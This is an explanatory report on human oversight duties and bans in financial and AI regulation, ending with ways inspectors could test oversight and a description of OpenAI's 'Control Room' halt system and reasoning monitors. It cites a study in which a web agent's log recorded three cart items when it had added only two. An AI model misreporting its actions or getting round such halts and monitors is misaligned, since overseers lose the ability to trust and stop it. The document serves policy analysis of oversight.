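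Banks complained that the 60-day presumption covered ordinary business. In 2018 the regulators proposed replacing the purpose test with an objective one, based on how a bank records a position in its accounts. The new test would have covered even some long-term investments, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Agencies Adopt Final Rule Implementing Key Elements of Volcker 2.0*. A memo from the FDIC (2019), one of the regulators, confirms that they dropped it. The table shows what they changed in 2019. It draws on a bulletin from another regulator, the OCC's *Volcker Rule* (2019), and on the dissent discussed below the table.

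| Subject | 2013 rule | 2019 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Position held for less than 60 days | Presumed to be short-term trading | No presumption |
| Position held for 60 days or longer | No presumption | Presumed not to be short-term trading |
| Banks subject to market-risk capital rules | Purpose test applies, alongside a test based on the capital rules | Only the test based on the capital rules applies |
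| Trading desk | The smallest discrete unit that trades | The bank designates its desks under broad criteria |
| Metrics | Include the age of a desk's holdings | Fewer metrics, reported quarterly, and only by banks with significant trading |

The regulators also chose to presume that a bank's own estimate of customer demand, which determines how much market making it may do, is correct. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Volcker Rule Amendments*, Berkovitz (2019) objected that banks would now choose their desks and set their own limits, and that regulators would struggle to act against any trading within those limits, even after large losses. Berkovitz was a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which helped write the rule.

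Fellow commissioner Quintenz (2019) replied in effect, in *Statement of Commissioner Brian D. Quintenz in Support of Amendments*, that the old presumption had been too hard to rebut. He added that banks holding about 93% of the system's trading assets and liabilities would still face the strictest compliance standards. This is not an adequate reply to Berkovitz, because the revision weakened those standards too. His argument against the old presumption is stronger, because a ban on speculation should not stop banks from managing their cash.

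A ban on AI systems "intended for" hacking would run into the same problem, because attackers and the people who fix flaws can use the same software to find them. Regulators would need their own presumptions and metrics, and companies would have good reasons to ask for exceptions.

### The short-selling bans of 2008

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. In September 2008, days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the SEC banned most short sales of nearly 1,000 financial stocks for about three weeks. Many other countries imposed their own bans. Governments feared that short sellers were driving down bank share prices.

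This ban was much easier to check than the Volcker rule. US brokers must mark sell orders as "long" or "short", so regulators can look for forbidden sales in the records without asking why anyone sold. The marks are not always right. For example, Knight marked many short sales "long" on 1 August 2012.

*Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) found that short selling in large stocks covered by the ban fell by about 77%. Short selling did not fall further partly because the ban exempted market makers. Share prices appeared unaffected, but market quality became much worse for all but the smallest quarter of the companies. For example, the gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell widened.

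Beber and Pagano (2013), in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, compared 30 countries, whose bans had different dates and covered different stocks. They found that the bans made shares harder to trade and prices slower to adjust to news. The bans did not support prices, except possibly for US financial stocks, and even that exception is doubtful because the US government announced its bank rescue plan at almost the same time as the ban. Beber and Pagano found the most harm in small companies' shares, while Boehmer and colleagues found it in larger companies' shares.

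This is better evidence than most bans produce, because economists could compare banned stocks with similar stocks that investors could still short. It shows that people can largely obey a ban without the ban achieving its purpose. Christopher Cox, who chaired the SEC in 2008, said at the end of that year that the commission would not impose the ban again, given what it had learned. But the SEC banned short selling only to support prices. If a legislature bans an AI capability because using it is itself harmful, a 77% fall in use would be a considerable success.

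### Models and named managers

A trading limit can catch an error in seconds, but a bank may not discover for years that a model has underestimated how many borrowers will default. US regulators addressed these slower discoveries in 2011 with guidance known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to validate their models and subject them to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed.

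In April 2026 the regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which keeps effective challenge but describes it as sound practice. The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that reason alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

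The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not a payment agent built on a language model. The bank is supposed to work out for itself which controls suit the agent. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use such systems. The current guidance leaves out the systems that most need an independent challenge, although there is a case for not writing detailed rules too early.

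Britain relies more on holding individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016 for banks, regulators must approve people before they take the most senior jobs, and each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area of responsibility, regulators can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, as employers must under the 1974 safety law, but it dropped the idea before the regime began.

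A regulator has used the regime to penalise a technology manager. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts for days or longer. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. Managers who buy AI from an outside developer will be in a similar position, and may find it harder to judge whether the product is ready.

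A statement of responsibilities makes it harder for managers to claim afterwards that a system was someone else's responsibility. Its value for AI depends on whether managers use their authority to delay or refuse a launch, and there is little public evidence of how often they do.

### What financial regulators have that AI regulators may lack

Large US banks have government examiners assigned to them all year. These examiners can see whether a bank's risk managers ever overrule its traders, which a yearly questionnaire would hardly show. The old model guidance was never a statute, so much of its force came from these examiners. An AI regulator with a few dozen staff that visits only after an accident would have to rely on self-assessments like Knight's.

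Licences let financial regulators act without first winning a long case about harm. A firm cannot operate as a broker without registering, and a British bank cannot appoint a senior manager without approval. In most places an AI developer needs no licence to train or release a model, though some proposals would change that.

Financial regulators also get records from more than one party. An exchange keeps its own record of each trade, so investigators can compare it with the broker's. The payment system would likewise keep an independent record of transfers made by the bank's payment agent. But if an AI agent rewrites a company's software or answers its staff's questions, the only records may come from the company or the agent.

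The market access rule also depends on a bottleneck, because every order has to pass through a broker to reach an exchange. Payment networks and cloud data centres could act as bottlenecks for stopping some AI systems, but not models people have downloaded to their own computers.

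## How does civilian AI law use bans and control duties?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains both kinds of rule. Article 5 bans certain practices, and Articles 14 and 26 require human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The high-risk category covers AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. In 2026 legislators added two bans and postponed the oversight duties.

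The Act separates providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. A lender that buys software to score loan applicants is a deployer, and the software company is the provider. The oversight duties would probably not apply to the payment agent from the first section, because moving money is not on the list of high-risk uses.

### What Article 5 bans

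The original Article 5, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has eight entries:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm;
- exploiting age, disability or poverty to the same effect;
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
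- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of images;
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using people's biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifying people in public by live facial recognition or similar means for law enforcement, with exceptions.

Most bans depend on a purpose, a place or a consequence, and few depend on what the software can do. For example, an employer may not use emotion recognition to find out whether staff are bored in meetings. A shop may use the same software on its customers, but the system then counts as high-risk and is subject to a duty of human oversight.

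Most of the bans also forbid selling a system or putting it into service, so they can stop a provider before anyone uses the product. The ban on live identification covers only use, so companies can still sell the cameras and software.

Human supervision usually doesn't make a banned use legal. A manager who checks every reading from the emotion detector still breaks the law. But the ban on predicting crime does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment based on objective facts about a crime. The rule on live identification is closer to a conditional ban. Police may use it for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, if a judge or an independent authority approves each use. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours.

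### The bans added in 2026

The European Commission has to review the EU AI Act's list of bans every year. Its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), drew on a database of 3,791 AI incidents reported from January 2024 to May 2025. The review found one clear gap in the list, which did not cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. One government also suggested banning AI intended to develop malware, but the Commission thought other EU laws covered that danger well enough and will keep monitoring it.

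The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 closed the gap with two new bans, which have applied since 2 December. Negotiators had agreed that the bans should be "framed narrowly", according to the Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026), to avoid catching harmless systems. A provider breaks the new rules in either of two cases:

- the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material;
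- the system foreseeably and reproducibly makes it without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

Suppose a company sells a general image generator that could produce such pictures if nothing stopped it. The product is legal if it has good filters and illegal if it doesn't, even if the company never wanted anyone to make such pictures with it. A customer breaks the law only by using it for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

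Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, describes this as a bar on systems that lack adequate technical safeguards, which is more exact than the Commission's description of it in its announcement as a ban on nudification apps. For general image generators it works like a conditional ban, except that the condition is a technical safeguard instead of human control, and no regulator has to approve the product first. According to the regulation's preamble, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability.

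This design lets useful image software stay on the market, but it is vague in the same way as a control duty. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A provider whose filter fails once in 10,000 attempts can argue that its safeguards are adequate because no other provider's filter does better.

The limit to "significant technical modification" matters most for models that people download. The provider has little defence if a user can remove the filter by deleting one line of code. It has a better defence if the user has to retrain the model, but retraining can be cheap, and the text does not specify how much work counts as significant. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, points out that the Commission's guidelines on the older bans do not cover the new ones. A consultation on draft guidelines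 for the new bans runs until 8 January 2027.

### What a human overseer must be able to do

Article 14 is a duty on providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
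- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

A loan officer using the credit-scoring software might need to know that its scores are unreliable for people who recently moved to the country. The officer would also need to see what lowered a particular score and be able to approve the loan anyway.

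The second item is weaker than it looks because it concerns only awareness of the bias. A provider can try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual and on the screen, but experiments are needed to find out whether people who have read the warning catch more errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for "effective" oversight as an unsolved challenge.

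The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must report this and suspend its use, and in that case the control duty acts as a temporary ban.

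Together, the two articles cover information, authority and the power to stop but, like the draft rules for autonomous weapons, they do not cover time. If the lender gives its officer 400 applications in an eight-hour shift, the officer has 72 seconds for each. The provider has still built in an override, and the lender has appointed someone with the authority to use it. An inspector could argue that 72 seconds is not "necessary support", but the articles set no minimum time that would settle the matter.

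Unlike other deployers, the lender, as a financial institution, also meets the AI Act's monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules it already has under financial law. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but those rules may be designed more to ensure that borrowers repay than to check whether the software refuses the wrong people.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

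If each checker would accept one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in 25. But two checkers looking at the same blurred photograph will tend to make the same mistake, so the second check adds much less. The rule is still among the easiest control duties to inspect, because the records should contain two names and two decisions for every match.

The rule has wide exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Authorities in these areas have the most obvious reasons to identify strangers from a distance, and a false match may deprive someone of their liberty. The rule would still bind a private user, such as a stadium looking for banned fans.

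### How the two forms have fared

The bans have a long head start over the oversight duties.

| | Article 5 bans | Oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the two new bans | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Start date before the 2026 amendments | Unchanged for the original eight | 2 August 2026 for listed uses; 2 August 2027 for regulated products |
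| Commission guidance | Guidelines since February 2025; only a draft for the new bans | Guidelines required, with technical standards running late |
| Maximum fine for a large company | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |

According to the amending regulation, the delay occurred because standards and guidance were late and national authorities were slow to be appointed. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once standards were ready. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will apply even if the standards are still missing, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline*.

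Part of the delay comes from the form of the rule. A company can stop inferring its employees' emotions without a technical standard, but it is harder to build "effective" oversight before anyone has settled what "effective" means. The bans needed interpretation too, and the Commission published non-binding guidelines two days after the bans took effect. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

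The transition rules also make the duties weaker than the bans, because they exempt systems already on sale from the duties and the bans have no comparable exemption. If the credit-scoring company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties after they begin, until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private lenders have no such deadline. Companies therefore have a reason to release products early and then avoid significant design changes.

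Another positive duty became weaker in 2026. The Act had required companies to do their best to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. Companies must now take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, but they need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

The maximum fines for breaking bans and duties can differ by more than the ratio of 7% to 3%. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* shows that the smallest companies face the lower of the two amounts for every kind of breach. Small mid-caps, the next size up, face the lower amount for breaches of duties but not for breaches of bans. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is €35 million for breaking a ban and €3 million for failing to provide oversight. For a large company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximums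 are €70 million and €30 million.

About a year after the first bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any fines or other action under them. The rules on penalties had applied since August 2025, but the enforcement powers began only in August 2026. National governments were also slow. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

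The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the bans as well as the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, along with AI built into the largest online platforms. It can order changes, impose fines, or accept a company's promises and make them binding. National authorities can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, usually within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Correcting the image generator would mean improving its filters, which is much the same remedy as for a breached control duty.

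The Commission had already turned to the EU's other digital laws, opening a formal investigation in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Act's bans took effect before its control duties, but there is no enforcement record yet to show whether the bans work better.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Europe has more experience with an older rule about human involvement in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests that companies planning oversight take cues from the GDPR.

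Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If a company relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

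Outside those exceptions, the lender can comply either by no longer using the software for decisions or by putting a person in the process so that the decision no longer rests "solely" on automation. Adding a person is usually cheaper. Article 22 is therefore a ban on decisions without human involvement, which is equivalent to a control duty, as shown in the first section. Unlike Article 14 of the AI Act, it doesn't list what the person must know or be able to do.

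The EU's data protection authorities tried to fill this gap with guidelines in 2018. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, when drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

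The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a different way around the rule in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

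The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the rules for automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its method, and the bank could not explain a method it did not know. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

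After *SCHUFA*, a credit score can fall under Article 22 even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Whether it does depends on how much the lender relies on the score, and the Court gave no figure. Suppose officers follow the score in 980 of 1,000 cases. They may be accepting it without checking, or they may be examining each file and finding that the score is usually right. The rate of agreement could be the same either way, so a court would also need to know how long the officers spent on each file and what happened in the other 20 cases.

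The AI Act also uses the word "solely". Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on a facial recognition match, whether the system works live or on recorded footage. One officer looking at the match may satisfy that wording, which makes the exceptions to the two-person check more important.

### Britain's change from restriction to permission

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, with effect from February 2026. Companies may now make most significant decisions by automated means alone if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result.

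The Act keeps the older approach for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. These decisions are still illegal without human involvement unless a narrow exception applies. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The main change is when a person has to get involved. Suppose a letting agency uses software to screen 1,000 prospective tenants. Under the old article, a person had to take part in every significant decision unless an exception applied. At two minutes each, that takes about 33 hours. Under the new rules, a person only has to review a case if the applicant asks. If 30 applicants ask, the agency can spend an hour on each, which is long enough to find a mistake, and still finish in 30 hours.

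The new rule also removes a reason to employ token reviewers, because the agency no longer needs a person in the process to make automation legal. But it relies on people to object. An applicant the software wrongly rejected may not suspect an error, or may need a flat that week and apply elsewhere. If the software wrongly rejects 100 people and only 30 of them complain, at least 70 errors will remain even if every review is perfect.

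The change is smaller for lenders, because they could often rely on the exception for contracts. It matters more to organisations that could not show that automation was necessary.

### South Korea's duty to manage and supervise

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, relies on duties and has no list of banned practices. It regulates "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for loan screening, hiring and medical care. Companies that offer such systems must have people manage and supervise them. They must also have plans to manage risks and protect users, explain results as far as technically possible, and keep records of what they did.

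The EU describes what an individual overseer must be able to do with the system, while the Korean statute makes supervision one item in a company's management programme and doesn't require a stop button or an override. This lets companies supervise a medical device differently from a loan model, and start without waiting for a technical standard. It also makes a breach harder to prove, because a company with a plan and a named supervisor can claim to comply even if the supervisor rarely looks at the system.

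South Korea's penalties are far lighter than the EU's. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised a period of at least a year without fines. A company that breaches its supervision duties can be fined only if it disobeys a government order to stop or correct the breach. Even a lender with no supervisor at all would pay nothing until the ministry had discovered this and the lender had ignored an order to fix it.

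## Can anyone check that humans are in control?

An inspector can check that a stop button works, that a company keeps logs, and that its overseers have training, enough colleagues and permission to override the system. But a control duty is meant to ensure that a person notices when the system is wrong and changes the outcome, which is harder to check. A lender could have all of these safeguards in place while its loan officers approve whatever the software recommends. The most direct test is to show the officers some wrong recommendations and count how many they catch.

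### What an inspector can see

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call oversight effective if it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. By that standard, a company's oversight can have any of the visible parts and still fail.

| What the inspector finds | What it establishes | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A working stop function | Someone can halt the system | Nobody notices a reason to halt it |
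| Logs | Who approved what, and when | The approver never read the case, or the log is inaccurate |
| Training records | Overseers took a course | They don't recognise an error when they meet one |
| Staffing records | How many cases each overseer handles | Overseers are tired, bored or busy with other work |
| Written authority to override | No company rule forbids it | Overriding slows people down, and the company pays them for speed |

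*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user study in which an AI agent's log was wrong. One participant was using a web-browsing agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded three items added to the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the agent had added only two. An inspector who read the log later would have made the same mistake, though the shop's own record would have revealed it.

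How much an inspector must do depends on the overseer's job. If the overseer only has to take over when the system fails, the inspector can just switch the system off in a drill and see whether the staff cope. If the overseer has to catch individual errors, the inspector needs test cases with known answers. Some companies claim that a person and a system together do better than either alone. To check that, the inspector would have to measure the person alone, the system alone, and the two together.

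Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. Schwemer and Koivisto similarly argue in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that EU legal rules on human involvement often risk providing the appearance of oversight without the substance.

### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum discuss how authorities could test compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be open to effective oversight. The methods they describe range from checklists to experiments.

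An auditor with a checklist would confirm, for example, that the overseers have been told about their tendency to trust the system too much, that they are adequately trained, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, and auditors already work this way. But a company can pass every check even if its overseers catch no errors. The checklist could also grow indefinitely, because an auditor could always ask for more detail about the overseers' skills, the length of their shifts, and other factors. It is also unclear how often to repeat the audit.

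In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they spotted its errors, stepped in when they should, and corrected the output accurately. Researchers could also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining a credit score. Experiments like these measure whether people can control the system, which is what the law is meant to ensure, but they require money and people who know how to run them. The results may not apply to medicine if the study was done in hiring, and may not even hold in the same setting after a software update or a change of staff.

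The three researchers suggest combining the methods by running an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. This is sensible, but it leaves open who decides whether an answer is clear. A company that has ticked every box will say that its answer is. The researchers also point out that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always explain afterwards why its arrangement was the best possible.

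Proving a failure after the event is harder still. Suppose a regulator suspects that a loan officer refused a good borrower because the software recommended it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, think a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. The officer may have read the file carefully and made the same mistake as the software. Psychologists usually establish a bias by studying many decisions under experimental conditions, and re-creating those conditions for one case would probably cost too much.

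They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the lender told its officers about the bias and the time stamps on the officers' decisions. Time stamps are better at exposing bad oversight than confirming good oversight. An approval four seconds after an officer opens a 20-page file shows that the officer didn't read it, but one after 70 seconds doesn't show what the officer was doing in that time.

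Sometimes nobody knows the right answer either. In Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, a provider counts its software as fair if it selects women at 80% or more of the rate for men. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, so it fails the provider's own test. An overseer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not treat the 80% figure as decisive. With so few candidates, picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. An inspector would have to decide what fairness required before judging whether the overseer was right.

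The AI Act also makes the provider responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias, although the deployer controls their workload, shifts and most of their training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers must have a matching duty, which is a plausible reading of the Act but not explicit in it.

### What experiments have found

Ben Green made the best-known case against oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because a promise of human oversight lets governments adopt faulty algorithms without fixing them.

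Part of his evidence was an experiment he ran with Yiling Chen in 2019. Participants judged criminal defendants awaiting trial, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that in some conditions the score widened the racial disparity in their judgments. The same book cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

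*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, the cases where a company would most want human help. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. On the questions it had right, participants who saw its suggestions did 17.4 percentage points better than unaided participants. On those it had wrong, they did 5.3 points better, but the confidence interval ran from −2.2 to 12.7, so the suggestions may not have helped.

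The participants were only slightly able to tell good suggestions from bad ones. They adopted the suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Rejecting a wrong suggestion would be enough for some duties, such as a bank clerk's duty to block suspicious payments, but a doctor who distrusts a diagnosis also has to find a better one.

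Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied the oversight of agents, which is harder because the overseer has to follow many steps. They ran three studies with 12 participants each. In the first, employees of a large technology firm who knew such tools used an agent for three errands, such as working out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts produced a wrong result, including 10 of the 12 on the aquarium question.

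The researchers then designed a better display, which set out the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. They report the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. With the new display, participants found errors faster (−0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85).

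These figures are rough because they come from only 12 people, but if the last one holds up, an inspector should give little weight to overseers who say they feel in control. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

### When oversight helps

Other studies are more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline whose staff used a risk score to decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. The study is good evidence because the decisions were real and the staff did not know that anyone would study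 them.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that several agent systems work better with a person involved than alone. One is CowPilot, a browser agent that lets its user reject or replace each step it suggests. Its developers reported in 2025 that people and the agent together completed 95% of tasks on five common websites, with the people carrying out 15.2% of the steps. The users could have done these everyday tasks themselves.

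The broadest evidence is a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* of −0.23). The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So an overseer who is worse at the task than the AI may make its decisions worse.

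These results suggest that an inspector should check whether the overseer has information that the system lacks, is competent at the task, and can act without much harm to their own interests. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong, and that overriding it should not count against people whose employer measures their speed. It also describes judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. The results of a test in the first month may therefore not hold in the second year.

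### Testing an overseer with planted errors

A regulator could test overseers without a research laboratory by planting errors in their ordinary work. Similarly, airport X-ray machines already sometimes add the image of a weapon to a scan of a real bag and record whether the screener reports it.

An inspector could test the loan officer from the previous section by adding fictional applications to the 400 the officer handles per shift. In each one, the software has made an obvious error, such as dropping a zero from the applicant's income, and recommends refusal. The officer should override the recommendation. The inspector records the officer's decision and removes the file before anyone acts on it.

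Suppose the law requires officers to catch more than 90% of such errors. If an officer's true catch rate were exactly 90%, the chance of catching *n* errors in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, assuming catches are independent. That is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. So an officer who catches all 29 has shown, with 95% confidence, a catch rate above 90%. An officer who misses one would need a test with 46 errors to show the same. To show a rate above 99%, the officer would have to catch 299 out of 299.

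If a regulator treated one miss as a breach, the test would penalise most officers who catch 95% of errors, because each has only about a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row (0.95²⁹). A longer test that allows a few misses is fairer. The regulator should also count how often officers override correct recommendations, because an officer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. Laux and Ruschemeier note that overcorrection costs the deployer money and can violate the rights of the people concerned.

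The pace of the test matters too. If the inspector put all 29 errors into one shift, about 7% of the officer's files would contain one, and the officer would soon be on the alert. At four errors per shift, the test would take eight shifts, and errors would stay rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched for tools in simulated luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did.

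Even a well-run test leaves a lot unknown, because the inspector can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. Suppose 5% of the software's real errors are unfamiliar and the officer never recognises them, but catches 99% of the rest. The overall catch rate is then 94%, which meets the standard, even though every unfamiliar error gets through. If those errors do the most damage, a high catch rate doesn't show that the officer can prevent the worst harm. Planting more familiar errors would not fix this.

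The result also covers only one officer, one version of the software and a period in which the officer may have suspected a test. An officer who catches every planted error still has no control if a manager routinely reverses the officer's overrides, so the inspector should follow some planted files to the final decision.

Despite these limits, planted errors would provide a numerical measure of "effective" oversight, which Article 14 lacks. A legislature could set a required score as a duty of result and let companies decide how to reach it, through smaller workloads, better displays or more breaks. The method suits work made up of many similar decisions with known right answers, but it would be of little use for an overseer whose job is to stop a single catastrophe.

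### A stop that an inspector can time

Some parts of control depend less on human attention and are easier to measure. OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's safeguards for its most advanced models, from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

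The company had described the system nine days earlier in OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

1. A monitoring system, or a person, sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop.
2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as terminated, the software refuses the request.

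The delay of up to 35 seconds happens because the software keeps a temporary copy of each permission. OpenAI is trying to shorten it. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is restored. The system covers all research jobs on OpenAI's frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public products have separate shutdown arrangements.

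An inspector could check most of this in an afternoon by ordering halts at random moments and timing them. If 59 halts in a row each took 35 seconds or less, the inspector could be 95% confident that more than 95% of all halts would, provided the trial jobs are typical. The inspector could also switch Control Room off and see whether the output stops. A rule would need to define when the clock starts. OpenAI counts from a "decision to intervene", while the time in the news report runs from when Control Room receives the order. The system can still meet its limit if managers argue for ten minutes before anyone sends the order.

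The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to notice a problem. With the monitoring it introduced in September, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Automated monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, track its internal state, and can page the safety and security staff. If an alert took the full 30 minutes, the halt would account for only about 2% of the total time, so an inspector who timed only the halt would miss most of the delay.

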